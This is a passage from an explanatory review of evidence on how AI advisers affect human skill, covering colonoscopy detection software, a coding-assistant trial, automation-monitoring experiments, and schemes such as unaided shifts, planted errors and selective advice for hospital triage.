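In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the findings are no reason to retreat from AI. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

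### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The designs differ in several ways:

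| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, and 7 who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies |
| Unaided work after exposure | On days with the software off, while doctors still used it on other days | After the clinics had removed the software |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
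| Period | About six months | November 2021 to June 2025 |

The Norwegian measure is easier to collect because it does not need a laboratory result, but it is less well validated. It also leaves out the smallest growths, which detection software is most often said to help find.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
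| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of detection after removal were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also did no better with the software on, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to lose any skill.

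The less experienced doctors benefited, but they were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about two years after they joined the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing may explain why the two studies disagree. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are using the software on other days, and recover once it is gone. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a reassuring signal, but over three years doctors may also improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

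### Learning with an AI

Someone who does well with an AI may have learned a lot from it or nothing at all, and the only way to tell is to test them without it. Macnamara and colleagues imagine one group of learners practising with a good AI assistant and another practising alone. The first group would probably improve faster and score higher while the assistant worked, but score lower than the second group if it failed. A hospital that looked only at results with the assistant on would think its trainees were doing very well and miss this weakness.

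Anthropic ran a randomised trial of roughly this kind with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. According to InfoQ (2026), they had all used the programming language Python weekly for at least a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer completed two coding tasks with Trio, and half of the engineers had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz, which had 14 questions according to DevClass (2026).

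Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that engineers who had used the AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had not averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though news reports describe it as "17% lower". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the gap as 0.74 standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.010, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the AI had made no difference. The engineers with AI learned less and did not finish significantly faster.

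The gap was particularly large in debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). This is worrying because an engineer who uses AI to write code needs that skill to check it. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it cannot show how long the gap would last. The trial also does not measure the loss of an old skill, since nobody had used Trio before.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. InfoQ reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have done well anyway.

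Bastani and colleagues' field experiment in high-school mathematics is more informative on this point, because the researchers decided which version of an AI tutor the students got. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* summarises the results. Students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better during practice but worse when they later had to work alone. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided this harm, so at least some of the harm depends on the tool's design.

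Other trials point in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes these three:

- In a trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved the essays they wrote but made no detectable difference to what they learned.
- Across trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.
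- In a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.

Some advisers may even train people well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software with three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the doctors who had learned with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look more carefully. That is plausible, because the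 software marks a spot for the doctor to examine, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise.

However, the result depends on only six doctors. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate fairly precise, but they cannot show whether the software improved the doctors who used it or was assigned better ones by chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of five trials, calls the effect on later unaided performance the priority question for future research.

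### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing a skill does not matter if nobody will need it. Surgeons now do many abdominal operations through small cuts, guided by a camera, and no longer train mainly in open surgery. They are presumably worse at open surgery than their predecessors. But patients usually recover faster from the newer operations, and hardly anyone would give that up to preserve the older skill.

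Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, comparing it to calculators and autopilots. They say that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts, a shift they call skill reallocation. A doctor using detection software might put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the folds where growths can hide. They consider this shift unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

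A rough calculation supports them. Let *B* be the nurses' accuracy before they had an adviser, *A* their accuracy with it, and *U* their unaided performance after they have come to rely on it. If the adviser is off for a share *t* of patients, average accuracy is

(1 − *t*)*·A* + *t·U*

This is better than *B* as long as *t* is less than (*A* − *B*)/(*A* − *U*). Say the nurses were right about 80% of patients before the adviser was introduced, and are now right about 90% with it and 70% without it. The hospital still does better with the adviser as long as it is off for fewer than half of the patients. If it is off for 1% of them, average accuracy is 89.8%. Skill loss alone is therefore a weak reason to refuse a good adviser.

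Surgeons now get less practice at open operations, but they may have to switch to one when a keyhole operation runs into heavy bleeding or dense scar tissue. Those are some of the most difficult open operations. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and it is why surgeons still have to learn open surgery.

### When people still need the skill

The obvious case is an outage, and Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems. Suppose the emergency department in the example sees 250 patients on a day when its adviser is down. Its nurses would triage 75 of them wrongly, compared with 50 before the hospital bought the adviser and 25 on a normal day with it. These errors all happen together, which an average doesn't show. If one nurse is out of practice, a colleague can help, but in an outage the colleagues are out of practice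 too.

People also need their skill for cases unlike those the adviser learned from. Macnamara and colleagues cite a new virus, an unusual injury from an accident, and a patient whose body differs from the norm. The adviser may be wrong about all of these even when it is running normally. Greengrass adds that never-skilling may be concentrated in ambiguous cases, because clinicians get the most help with them. If so, clinicians would learn least about the patients for whom they most need their own judgement.

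Nurses have to judge the adviser's output every day, even if the system never fails. The calculation above treated 90% accuracy with the adviser as fixed, but some of that accuracy may come from nurses catching its mistakes. Suppose the adviser alone is right about 85% of patients and the nurses' corrections add the other five points. If nurses lose the skill to make those corrections, *A* falls to 85%, and the adviser is worth having only if it is off for less than a third of patients. If a software update then cut its accuracy to 78% and nobody noticed, the hospital would do worse than before it had an adviser, even with no outages.

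Judging an answer may take less skill than producing one. A nurse who could no longer triage a full waiting room quickly might still see that level 5 is wrong for a man struggling to breathe, but she might not notice a level 4 that should have been a 3. The engineers' trouble with debugging suggests that people who let an AI do the work can become worse at finding faults in particular. DevClass quotes the same concern from the AI safety research programme behind the trial, that supervising more capable systems gets harder if people's own abilities weaken.

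A hospital does not have to preserve every skill. It could let nurses forget the details of a scoring chart they can look up, while making sure they can still recognise a very sick patient. How fast a skill comes back also matters. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that doctors recover their skills once the software is gone, a hospital that plans to withdraw an adviser could give its staff a few weeks to get back into practice. Staff have no such time in an outage, so the hospital has to keep them in practice beforehand, perhaps with scheduled shifts without the adviser.

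## Handing the task back to people at intervals

Periodic disengagement, such as an occasional shift without the triage adviser, is meant to keep nurses skilled enough to cope when the adviser is unavailable. It is also meant to improve monitoring, since people who have just done a task themselves may check the machine more carefully once it is running again. These aims can call for different timetables. The number of patients a nurse triages unaided probably matters most for preserving skill. The benefit to monitoring depends on how long the extra care lasts, and if it wears off within a day, one unaided shift a month will hardly help.

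### Ten minutes of manual control

The most direct evidence on monitoring comes from a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, again gave people other tasks to do while they watched for engine problems that an automated routine had missed. The participants completed three 30-minute sessions in one of three arrangements:

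| Minutes | Handback for everyone | Handback for poor monitors | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Engine task automated | Engine task automated | Engine task automated |
| 40–50 | Everyone does the engine task by hand | Only people whose monitoring has fallen short of a set standard do it by hand | Engine task automated |
| 50–90 | Engine task automated | Engine task automated | Engine task automated |

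In the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, both handback groups caught significantly more.

Handing the task back to everyone is a cleaner test than handing it back only to people who had monitored poorly. Regression to the mean could explain part of the poor monitors' improvement, but not the improvement in a group that all got the task back regardless of score.

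It is unclear why the handback worked. Doing the engine task may have reminded people what a faulty reading looks like, or the interruption may have broken their routine, as in the 1993 experiment, where people monitored better when the automation's reliability kept changing. If the handback helped by breaking the routine, one scheduled at the same hour every week could become part of the routine and stop working.

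The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the handback, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last until the next day or through months of use. It also measured monitoring, not manual skill. The participants were watching for problems that a machine had missed, whereas a triage nurse is given a recommendation that may be wrong. Experts may also respond differently, because a nurse who has done 20 years of unaided triage may not need reminding what a sick patient looks like.

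Failures are also far more common in such simulations than in a hospital. In one experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which used a similar simulation, the automation missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes. People who take a task back under those conditions soon learn that checking is worthwhile.

Another experiment in the 1992 report tested whether the handover itself does harm. Its 24 participants repeated a cycle of ten minutes by hand, ten with one task automated, and ten by hand again. They did about as well after the automated period as before it. But each task was automated for only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in performance. Parasuraman and colleagues also left open whether the results would hold for long cycles, in which a machine does the task for long periods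 and a person takes over briefly. A weekly shift without the triage adviser would be a very long cycle, so the results may not apply to it.

### Timetables and triggers

A hospital could hand the task back on a schedule or in response to a trigger, such as a nurse's poor monitoring. The second option is a form of adaptive automation, the subject of much of the later research.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with either fixed automation or manual work. With adaptive automation, scores were higher by about 0.35 standard deviations for task performance and about 0.30 for safety, which included how well people handled failures. People also found the work less demanding, by about 0.50 standard deviations. In a 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley, overall output depended mainly on how much of the task was automated, but adaptive intervals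 improved people's performance on a secondary monitoring task.

These averages provide little evidence about periodic disengagement because they combine systems that hand work to people with systems that take it away. A lighter workload would also be a surprising result of switching an adviser off. The figures are also approximate. Johnson gives confidence intervals of exactly the same width for all three outcomes, which is odd for results from different measures.

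None of the 35 studies Johnson reviewed measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, because the machine had handled the critical parts. Switching between person and machine therefore doesn't guarantee useful practice. For example, a nurse who took over only on quiet mornings would get little experience of the patients who are hard to place.

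Changes triggered by a person's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits in Johnson's review. They sometimes raised workload, fatigue and anxiety, and could feel like a reprimand. Handing the task back to people who monitored poorly did work in the 1996 experiment, but there the person took over from the machine, whereas in Johnson's examples the machine takes over when a person falters. Being given more to do may feel less like a punishment than losing control, although a nurse who is the only one on her shift without the adviser might find it just as punishing.

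A trigger limits unaided work to the people who need it, but a hospital would need a good way to identify them. If it switched the adviser off for nurses who had not overridden it in their last 200 patients, some would learn to reject a harmless recommendation now and then to keep it on. A timetable is cruder, but staff can prepare for it and nobody is singled out.

In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, though the research on this was limited. Systems worked better when they followed the etiquette that human crew members use with each other, which presumably includes warning people before handing them a task. They found few detailed guidelines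 for designing such systems.

They also point out that a plant or hospital cannot easily hand work back to people once it has cut its staff to the number it needs with automation running. Labour makes up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, and designers of new plants hope to use automation to employ fewer people.

### Flying by hand

Aviation already has official guidance on practising without automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular for airlines, charter operators and training centres, covers both manual flying and the management of automated systems. Its recommendations are not binding by themselves. According to Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022), the FAA was responding to persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports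 that the draft circular encouraged operators to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on regular flights, not only in training.

The FAA goes further in an extract that bLizZuE, a member of an online pilots' forum, posted under the title *AC 120-123*. It encourages pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. It also suggests practising with different combinations of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer to stay on the planned path.

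The flight director is in effect an adviser. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on moves the controls by hand while still following its recommendations. That maintains manual skill but does less for judgement, which had faded most in the study of pilots by Casner and others. A triage nurse who typed the level herself with the software's recommendation on the screen would get similarly little practice at judgement. She would need to work with the recommendation hidden.

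Guidance of this kind shows what a regulator thinks is sensible, but not whether pilots follow it or whether those who do are better in an emergency. Airlines can arrange practice more safely than most hospitals. The crew can choose a clear day and a quiet approach, a second pilot is watching, and they can usually turn the autopilot back on by pressing a button. A nurse working alone at the front desk has none of this unless the hospital provides it.

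### What hospitals do and what people propose

There appears to be no published example of a hospital scheduling work without its AI to keep staff in practice. Existing measures are more general. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees may use it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adopting safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement.

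Guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) draws explicitly on aviation's experience with autopilots. It advises hospitals to monitor how AI tools perform in practice and to teach clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It does not suggest planned periods without AI.

*Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, from Sermo, which runs an online network for doctors, suggests that physicians read some scans without AI. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese article on skill loss among doctors, lists milder measures. Doctors could record their own assessment before seeing the AI's, or the software could delay its suggestion or require a reason for accepting it. According to VietNamNet, no clinical trial has shown that any of these strategies prevents skill loss.

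### Simulators and planted errors

Simulated cases let a nurse practise without putting a patient at risk. A trainer can also give her ten difficult cases in a row, whereas in an ordinary unaided shift only one patient in 40 might be difficult. The main drawback is the time they take, which may be modest. Suppose she triages 6,000 patients a year and the hospital wants her to do 1.5% of them unaided. Simulating those 90 cases, at three minutes each, would take four and a half hours.

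A written case is easier than a real patient in some ways, though. Somebody has already decided which facts to include, so the nurse doesn't have to notice that a man is sweating. A simulation also can't easily show whether the waiting room would back up if every nurse worked without the adviser. One real unaided shift could show that, and the hospital could treat it as a test of its fallback. Whether simulator practice makes people monitor better afterwards is also unclear, since the participants in 1996 took back the same task they had been monitoring.

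Planted errors directly test whether people are monitoring the adviser. The adviser occasionally shows a recommendation its designers know is wrong, and the hospital records whether the nurse rejects it. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

Planted errors could make checking worthwhile again. In the earlier example, a nurse had reason to check only if the adviser erred more than 2.5% of the time. If it errs 2% of the time and the hospital plants errors in another 1% of cases, the total is 3%, so she has reason to check, provided she minds missing a planted error as much as a real one. The hospital would also learn what share of errors its nurses catch, which is otherwise hard to find out.

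The 1992 experiments come closest to a test. In the first, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small deviations in the automation, such as a slow drift in the steering or a delay in switching off a pump, and asked people to report them afterwards. People reported between 25% and 50% of them, depending on the task. This shows that planted errors can measure attention, but not that they improve it.

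The other 1992 experiment suggests how to plant errors. As in the 1993 experiment, people caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, and they were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. When its reliability was constant, they caught far fewer, and the number it missed made no significant difference to the share they caught. So a hospital that planted errors at a steady rate might gain little, and would do better to plant several one week and none the next.

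For the last 20 minutes of that experiment, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others. Poor monitoring may therefore carry over into an outage, at least for a while.

Planted errors are risky because some nurses will accept them. The software would have to correct a planted level before it affected the patient's place in the queue, and a fault in that mechanism could hurt somebody. Nurses may also come to assume that any strange recommendation is a test and reject it without reporting it. The hospital would then be slower to discover a real fault.

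### Help designed to teach

Another option is to leave the system on but change the help it gives. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed a driving assistant meant to improve the driver's own skill. They started from a theory in educational psychology that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. For each situation on the road, the system estimates how much there is to learn as

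(expected score with help) − (expected score without help)

Situations get a low value if they are easy, because the driver does well with or without help, or hopeless, because help makes little difference. The assistant steers the driver towards high-value situations while considering how well the car is doing. The method also reduces help in those situations, so that drivers can tell which results are their own.

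Sixty people, mostly university students, tried this in a driving simulator. Half drove laps of a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. Within each task, ten people practised with the new assistant, ten with ordinary assistance that blended their steering with an expert's, and ten without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising.

On the racetrack, people who practised with the new assistant improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who used ordinary assistance. In parking, the clear advantage came when the car started from an unfamiliar angle, where the improvement was more than seven times as large. Ratios like these can exaggerate the benefit, because if ordinary assistance teaches almost nothing, even a small gain is several times larger.

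Unaided practice improved lap times significantly more than the new assistant did, although drivers who had used the assistant became smoother and closer to an expert's path. The assistant's main advantage was safety, since drivers using it had roughly half as many collisions during practice. That would matter a great deal on a real road, but simulator collisions hurt nobody. So the method is most useful where people have to practise on the job.

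The experiment lasted about an hour and taught people something new. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted, and they call for longer studies. The results also do not show that such an assistant would stop an experienced person from losing a skill.

The method would also be hard to apply to triage. A driving assistant can steer a learner towards a useful corner, but a hospital can't choose which patients arrive. People also have the most to learn in situations where help makes the greatest difference to the result, so giving a nurse less help with those patients would do the most harm. The same rule would be a good way to choose her practice cases in a simulator.

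### When switching off is worthwhile

Periodic disengagement lowers accuracy while the adviser is off, and may raise it at other times. Let *A* be the nurses' accuracy with the adviser, *H* their accuracy without it, and *k* the share of patients they deliberately triage unaided. Let *q* be the share of patients for whom the adviser is unavailable anyway, and *D* the number of percentage points of unaided accuracy that the practice preserves. Finally, let *m* be the gain from better monitoring while the adviser is on, averaged over all patients. The net effect on accuracy is then roughly

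−*k*·(*A* − *H*) + *q·D* + *m*

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Say nurses are right about 90% of patients with the adviser and 82% without it, and would be right about only 76% without it if they never practised. Then *A* − *H* is 8 points and *D* is 6. If the adviser is down for 2% of patients and monitoring does not improve at all, switching it off is worthwhile only if *k* is below

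(0.02 × 6) / 8 = 1.5%

For every 10,000 patients, the results at different values of *k* are:

| Share triaged unaided by plan | Extra errors on those patients | Errors avoided during outages | Errors that better monitoring must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 12 | None |
| 1.5% | 12 | 12 | None |
| 5% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 68 |

A limit of 1.5% allows a department with three equally busy shifts a day only one unaided shift about every three weeks. A nurse who works 150 shifts a year would get about two of them. It is hard to believe that two shifts would preserve six points of accuracy, and if they preserved only two points, the limit would fall to 0.5%, or less than one shift a year for each nurse. The limit also depends on how often the adviser fails. An outage rate of 2% means the adviser is down for about a week a year. If it were down for only one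 day a year, the limit would be about 0.2%.

Keeping staff skilled for outages is therefore a weak reason to switch off a good adviser, particularly if simulated cases could preserve the same skill. Errors on planned shifts may do less harm, though, because the hospital can choose a quiet night and put an extra senior nurse on duty, whereas an outage may come at the worst time. If an error in an outage does twice as much harm as one on a planned shift, the limit doubles to 3%.

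The case for anything more frequent depends on *m*. One unaided shift a week covers about 5% of patients, so better monitoring would have to prevent 28 errors per 10,000 patients. If the adviser alone is wrong for 15% of patients, it makes about 1,400 errors on the patients triaged with it on. The nurses would only have to catch an extra 2% of those errors, without rejecting more of its correct recommendations.

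But this assumes that the extra care lasts all week. If it lasted only for the shift after each unaided one, those shifts would contain about 73 of the adviser's errors, and nurses would have to catch 28 more of them than they do now, which would be much harder. The 1996 experiment found a benefit over the following 40 minutes, which is consistent with either assumption.

Keeping people skilled may also raise *m* directly, because a skilled nurse is better at judging a recommendation. VietNamNet describes a simulated mammography test in which the AI made wrong suggestions. The least experienced doctors read 20% of the scans correctly, those with moderate experience 25%, and the most experienced 46%. These doctors differed in more than practice, and even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. Still, if practice made a nurse slightly better at catching errors in daily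 use, it could easily prevent more errors than the 12 avoided in outages.

To estimate *m*, a hospital could introduce unaided shifts in randomly chosen departments and have experts review a sample of cases from ordinary shifts in those departments and in the others. Until then, a hospital that switches its adviser off every week is relying on an effect that nobody has measured in patients.

### Whether patients may receive less help

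When a hospital switches off a good adviser to give staff practice, patients who arrive on that shift face a higher risk of error, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In the example, each patient's chance of being given the wrong triage level rises from 10% to 18%. A patient could fairly object that the hospital had a better tool and chose not to use it.

Hospitals already ask something similar of patients when trainees treat them. A first-year doctor is slower and makes more mistakes than a consultant, but if trainees didn't treat patients, there would be no consultants in 20 years. Patients have a long-term interest in that training. "I want great clinicians to take care of me when I am old," says Eric Poon of Duke Health in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

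The comparison has limits, because trainees cannot become competent without real patients, whereas an experienced nurse may be able to keep much of her skill by practising on simulated ones. A trainee also has a supervisor who can step in. The future need for the nurse's skill is also less certain. In the same article, the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues lacked practice at open surgery, but over the following 15 to 20 years technology improved until they could deal with many complications without it. If hospitals had given some patients open operations during those years purely for practice, those patients would have suffered to maintain a skill that surgeons came to need less often.

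Periodic disengagement is easiest to defend if it makes patients safer overall. Before anyone falls ill, nobody knows who will arrive on an unaided shift, so everyone has reason to prefer a policy that lowers their total risk, even though it leaves a few people worse off on the day. This argument holds only if the risk is shared fairly. If the adviser is always off on Tuesday nights, people who work days and can only come in at night bear more of the risk, so the hospital should rotate the unaided shifts. The argument also fails if training on a simulator would bring the same benefit.

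Consent is difficult to obtain in an emergency department. A patient with chest pain can't look for a hospital where the software is switched on, and asking him to decide would delay his care. For a planned scan, a clinic could explain the arrangement and let patients decline.

The hospital can also reduce the risk to patients. It could keep the adviser running out of sight during unaided shifts and have it raise an alarm only when the nurse rates a patient as much less urgent than it does. If this cut the loss of accuracy from eight points to four, the limit on *k* in the example would double to 3%. Nurses might rely on the alarm and get less out of the practice, but that seems better than leaving a patient to have a heart attack in the waiting room.

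## Advisers that give advice only some of the time

With selective advice, the adviser stays on and a rule determines, case by case, whether the nurse sees a recommendation, whereas during an unaided shift the adviser is off for every patient who arrives that night.

The patients she sorts alone are then no longer a cross-section of those who come in, as they are on an unaided night. A rule may leave her only the easy patients or only the hard ones, which changes what she practises. It is also unclear whether scattered unaided cases would improve her monitoring as ten minutes of manual control did in the 1996 experiment.

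### Three rules for withholding advice

The first rule withholds advice when the system is uncertain. Developers have trained language models to do this, accepting fewer answers in return for fewer wrong ones, according to a review of earlier work by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Whether it helps depends on how well the person does alone. Take these invented figures:

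| | Share of patients | Adviser right | Nurse right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Unclear cases | 20% | 60% | 70% |

If the nurse follows every recommendation she sees, she judges 88% of patients correctly with constant advice and 90% when the adviser withholds advice on the unclear cases. Recommendations on the unclear cases are wrong 40% of the time, but they would still help if she were wrong more often without them. If she judged only half of those cases correctly on her own, withholding advice would lower her overall accuracy to 86%.

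The second rule makes that comparison directly and withholds advice when the person is likely to do as well alone. Wolczynski and others have also worked on fitting such a rule to each person's strengths. The data is hard to get, because a hospital can estimate a nurse's unaided performance only from decisions she made unaided, and the estimate goes out of date if her skill fades. The rule also gives her practice mostly on patients she can already handle. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) notes that education researchers call the tension between helping people and letting them learn the "assistance dilemma".

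Under the third rule, the adviser shows its recommendation only after the person has recorded their own view, so every patient still benefits from the adviser.

The nurse needs to know which rule is in force. Under the first rule, an empty box is a sign that the case is hard, while under the second it is a sign that she can manage. If she mistook the first rule for the second, she would give less attention to the patients who most needed it.

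### An experiment with advice withheld at random

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to a selective adviser, not how well any particular rule works. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455, using criteria set in advance to exclude bots, inattentive participants and people who misunderstood the instructions. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Every scenario had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right.

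| Decisions | Selective adviser (242 people) | Constant adviser (213 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Advice on both | Advice on both |
| 3–6 | Advice on two, and "No advice available" on two picked at random | Advice on all four, with two picked at random on which it recommends the other good option |
| 7–8 | Recommends a good option the participant has not chosen | The same |

The researchers told the first group that the AI would offer recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, but it actually withheld them at random. This let the researchers measure how participants reacted to selective advice separately from the quality of any rule for when to give it. All the advice in both groups was correct.

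The main measure was how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions. The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, roughly the top 30% on the researchers' scale.

| | Constant adviser | Selective adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016 in the main analysis), although the fall among non-experts, taken alone, could be due to chance.

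Selective advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest in the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases in which an expert's first answer was wrong. Before the selective adviser first withheld a recommendation, experts accepted 61% of its advice and 57% of the constant adviser's. Afterwards, the rate rose to 67% with the selective adviser and fell to 41% with the constant one. These percentages come from only 182 decisions.

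The researchers attribute the difference to the tiring work of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement. Experts rated this burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale with the selective adviser and 2.6 with the constant one, while non-experts rated it at 2.8 with both. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15, so most of the effect may have some other cause.

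One possible explanation is that experts tired of being told to swap one good option for another. In the first six decisions, the constant adviser disagreed with people about three times on average, and the selective one about once. Wolczynski and colleagues checked this and found that experts whom the constant adviser contradicted more often were no less willing to accept its advice later. But with only 55 experts, the check could easily have missed an effect.

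Higher acceptance of advice does not always lead to better decisions. In the last two decisions, experts ended up with a good option 87% of the time with the selective adviser and 78% with the constant one, while non-experts did so 85% and 90% of the time. But people with the selective adviser had gone without some good advice in earlier decisions. Averaged over all eight decisions, experts did about equally well with either adviser (right about 85% of the time with the selective one and 84% with the constant one), while non-experts did worse with the selective one (about 87%, compared with 92%). The loss should be smaller if the adviser uses a rule that is better than chance at picking when to give advice.

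The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and did not test professionals in their own field. The advice was also never wrong, so accepting more of it could do no harm, whereas accepting more advice from a triage adviser that makes mistakes could.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of advice to how expert users think they are, which a short questionnaire can measure. Users' opinion of their own expertise predicted how they reacted to missing advice, but their actual accuracy did not. The suggestion needs care, because a hospital that followed it would give less advice to its most confident nurses, including the overconfident ones.

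### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing any advice, so it cannot show what the third rule adds. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept*, come closer. They randomly assigned 900 people, mostly students and early-career workers in China, to write a short argumentative essay in one of three ways:

- **Reasoning first.** The AI panel stayed locked until the writer had submitted a position and an outline. Writers then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words.
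- **Direct adoption.** The instructions were to have the AI produce the essay and use it with minimal changes.
- **No AI.**

About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay on a different topic without AI. Two raters who did not know who had used AI scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. In the 659 essays of the main analysis, direct adopters scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never had the AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). People who had reasoned first scored 0.21 points higher than the no-AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

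Reasoning first also produced better essays while the AI was available, by 0.78 points over direct adoption, and took about a minute longer. If that carried over to triage, the hospital would get better decisions both with and without the adviser. But an extra minute would be two-thirds of the 90 seconds a nurse has for each patient.

The most likely alternative explanation is practice. The no-AI group had just written an essay themselves and most of the direct adopters had not, so the adopters may have been less warmed up for the second essay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. They did not preregister the study, and they removed 69 people from the no-AI group because their writing looked AI-generated. Including those people did not change the result.

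Direct adoption and reasoning first were both extremes that participants were instructed to follow, and reasoning first involved much more than recording a view. A nurse who taps "3" before the screen shows her a "2" has recorded a view without writing an outline or arguing with anybody. She might also tap a number at random to unlock the recommendation. About a fifth of the people told to reason first never submitted an acceptable outline, even though the study was logging what they did.

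### Help on request

The user could also decide when to have advice. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial of this by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, with more than 200 chess students. All the students practised against a chess engine. At critical moments the program alerted them that there was a best move to find, and after they moved, it showed whether they had found it. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

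Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. The gap was still there weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. Students with the button played better during training, but they completed 24% fewer training games. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. They knew the button was bad for them, and one told the researchers that using it would not win games against people later.

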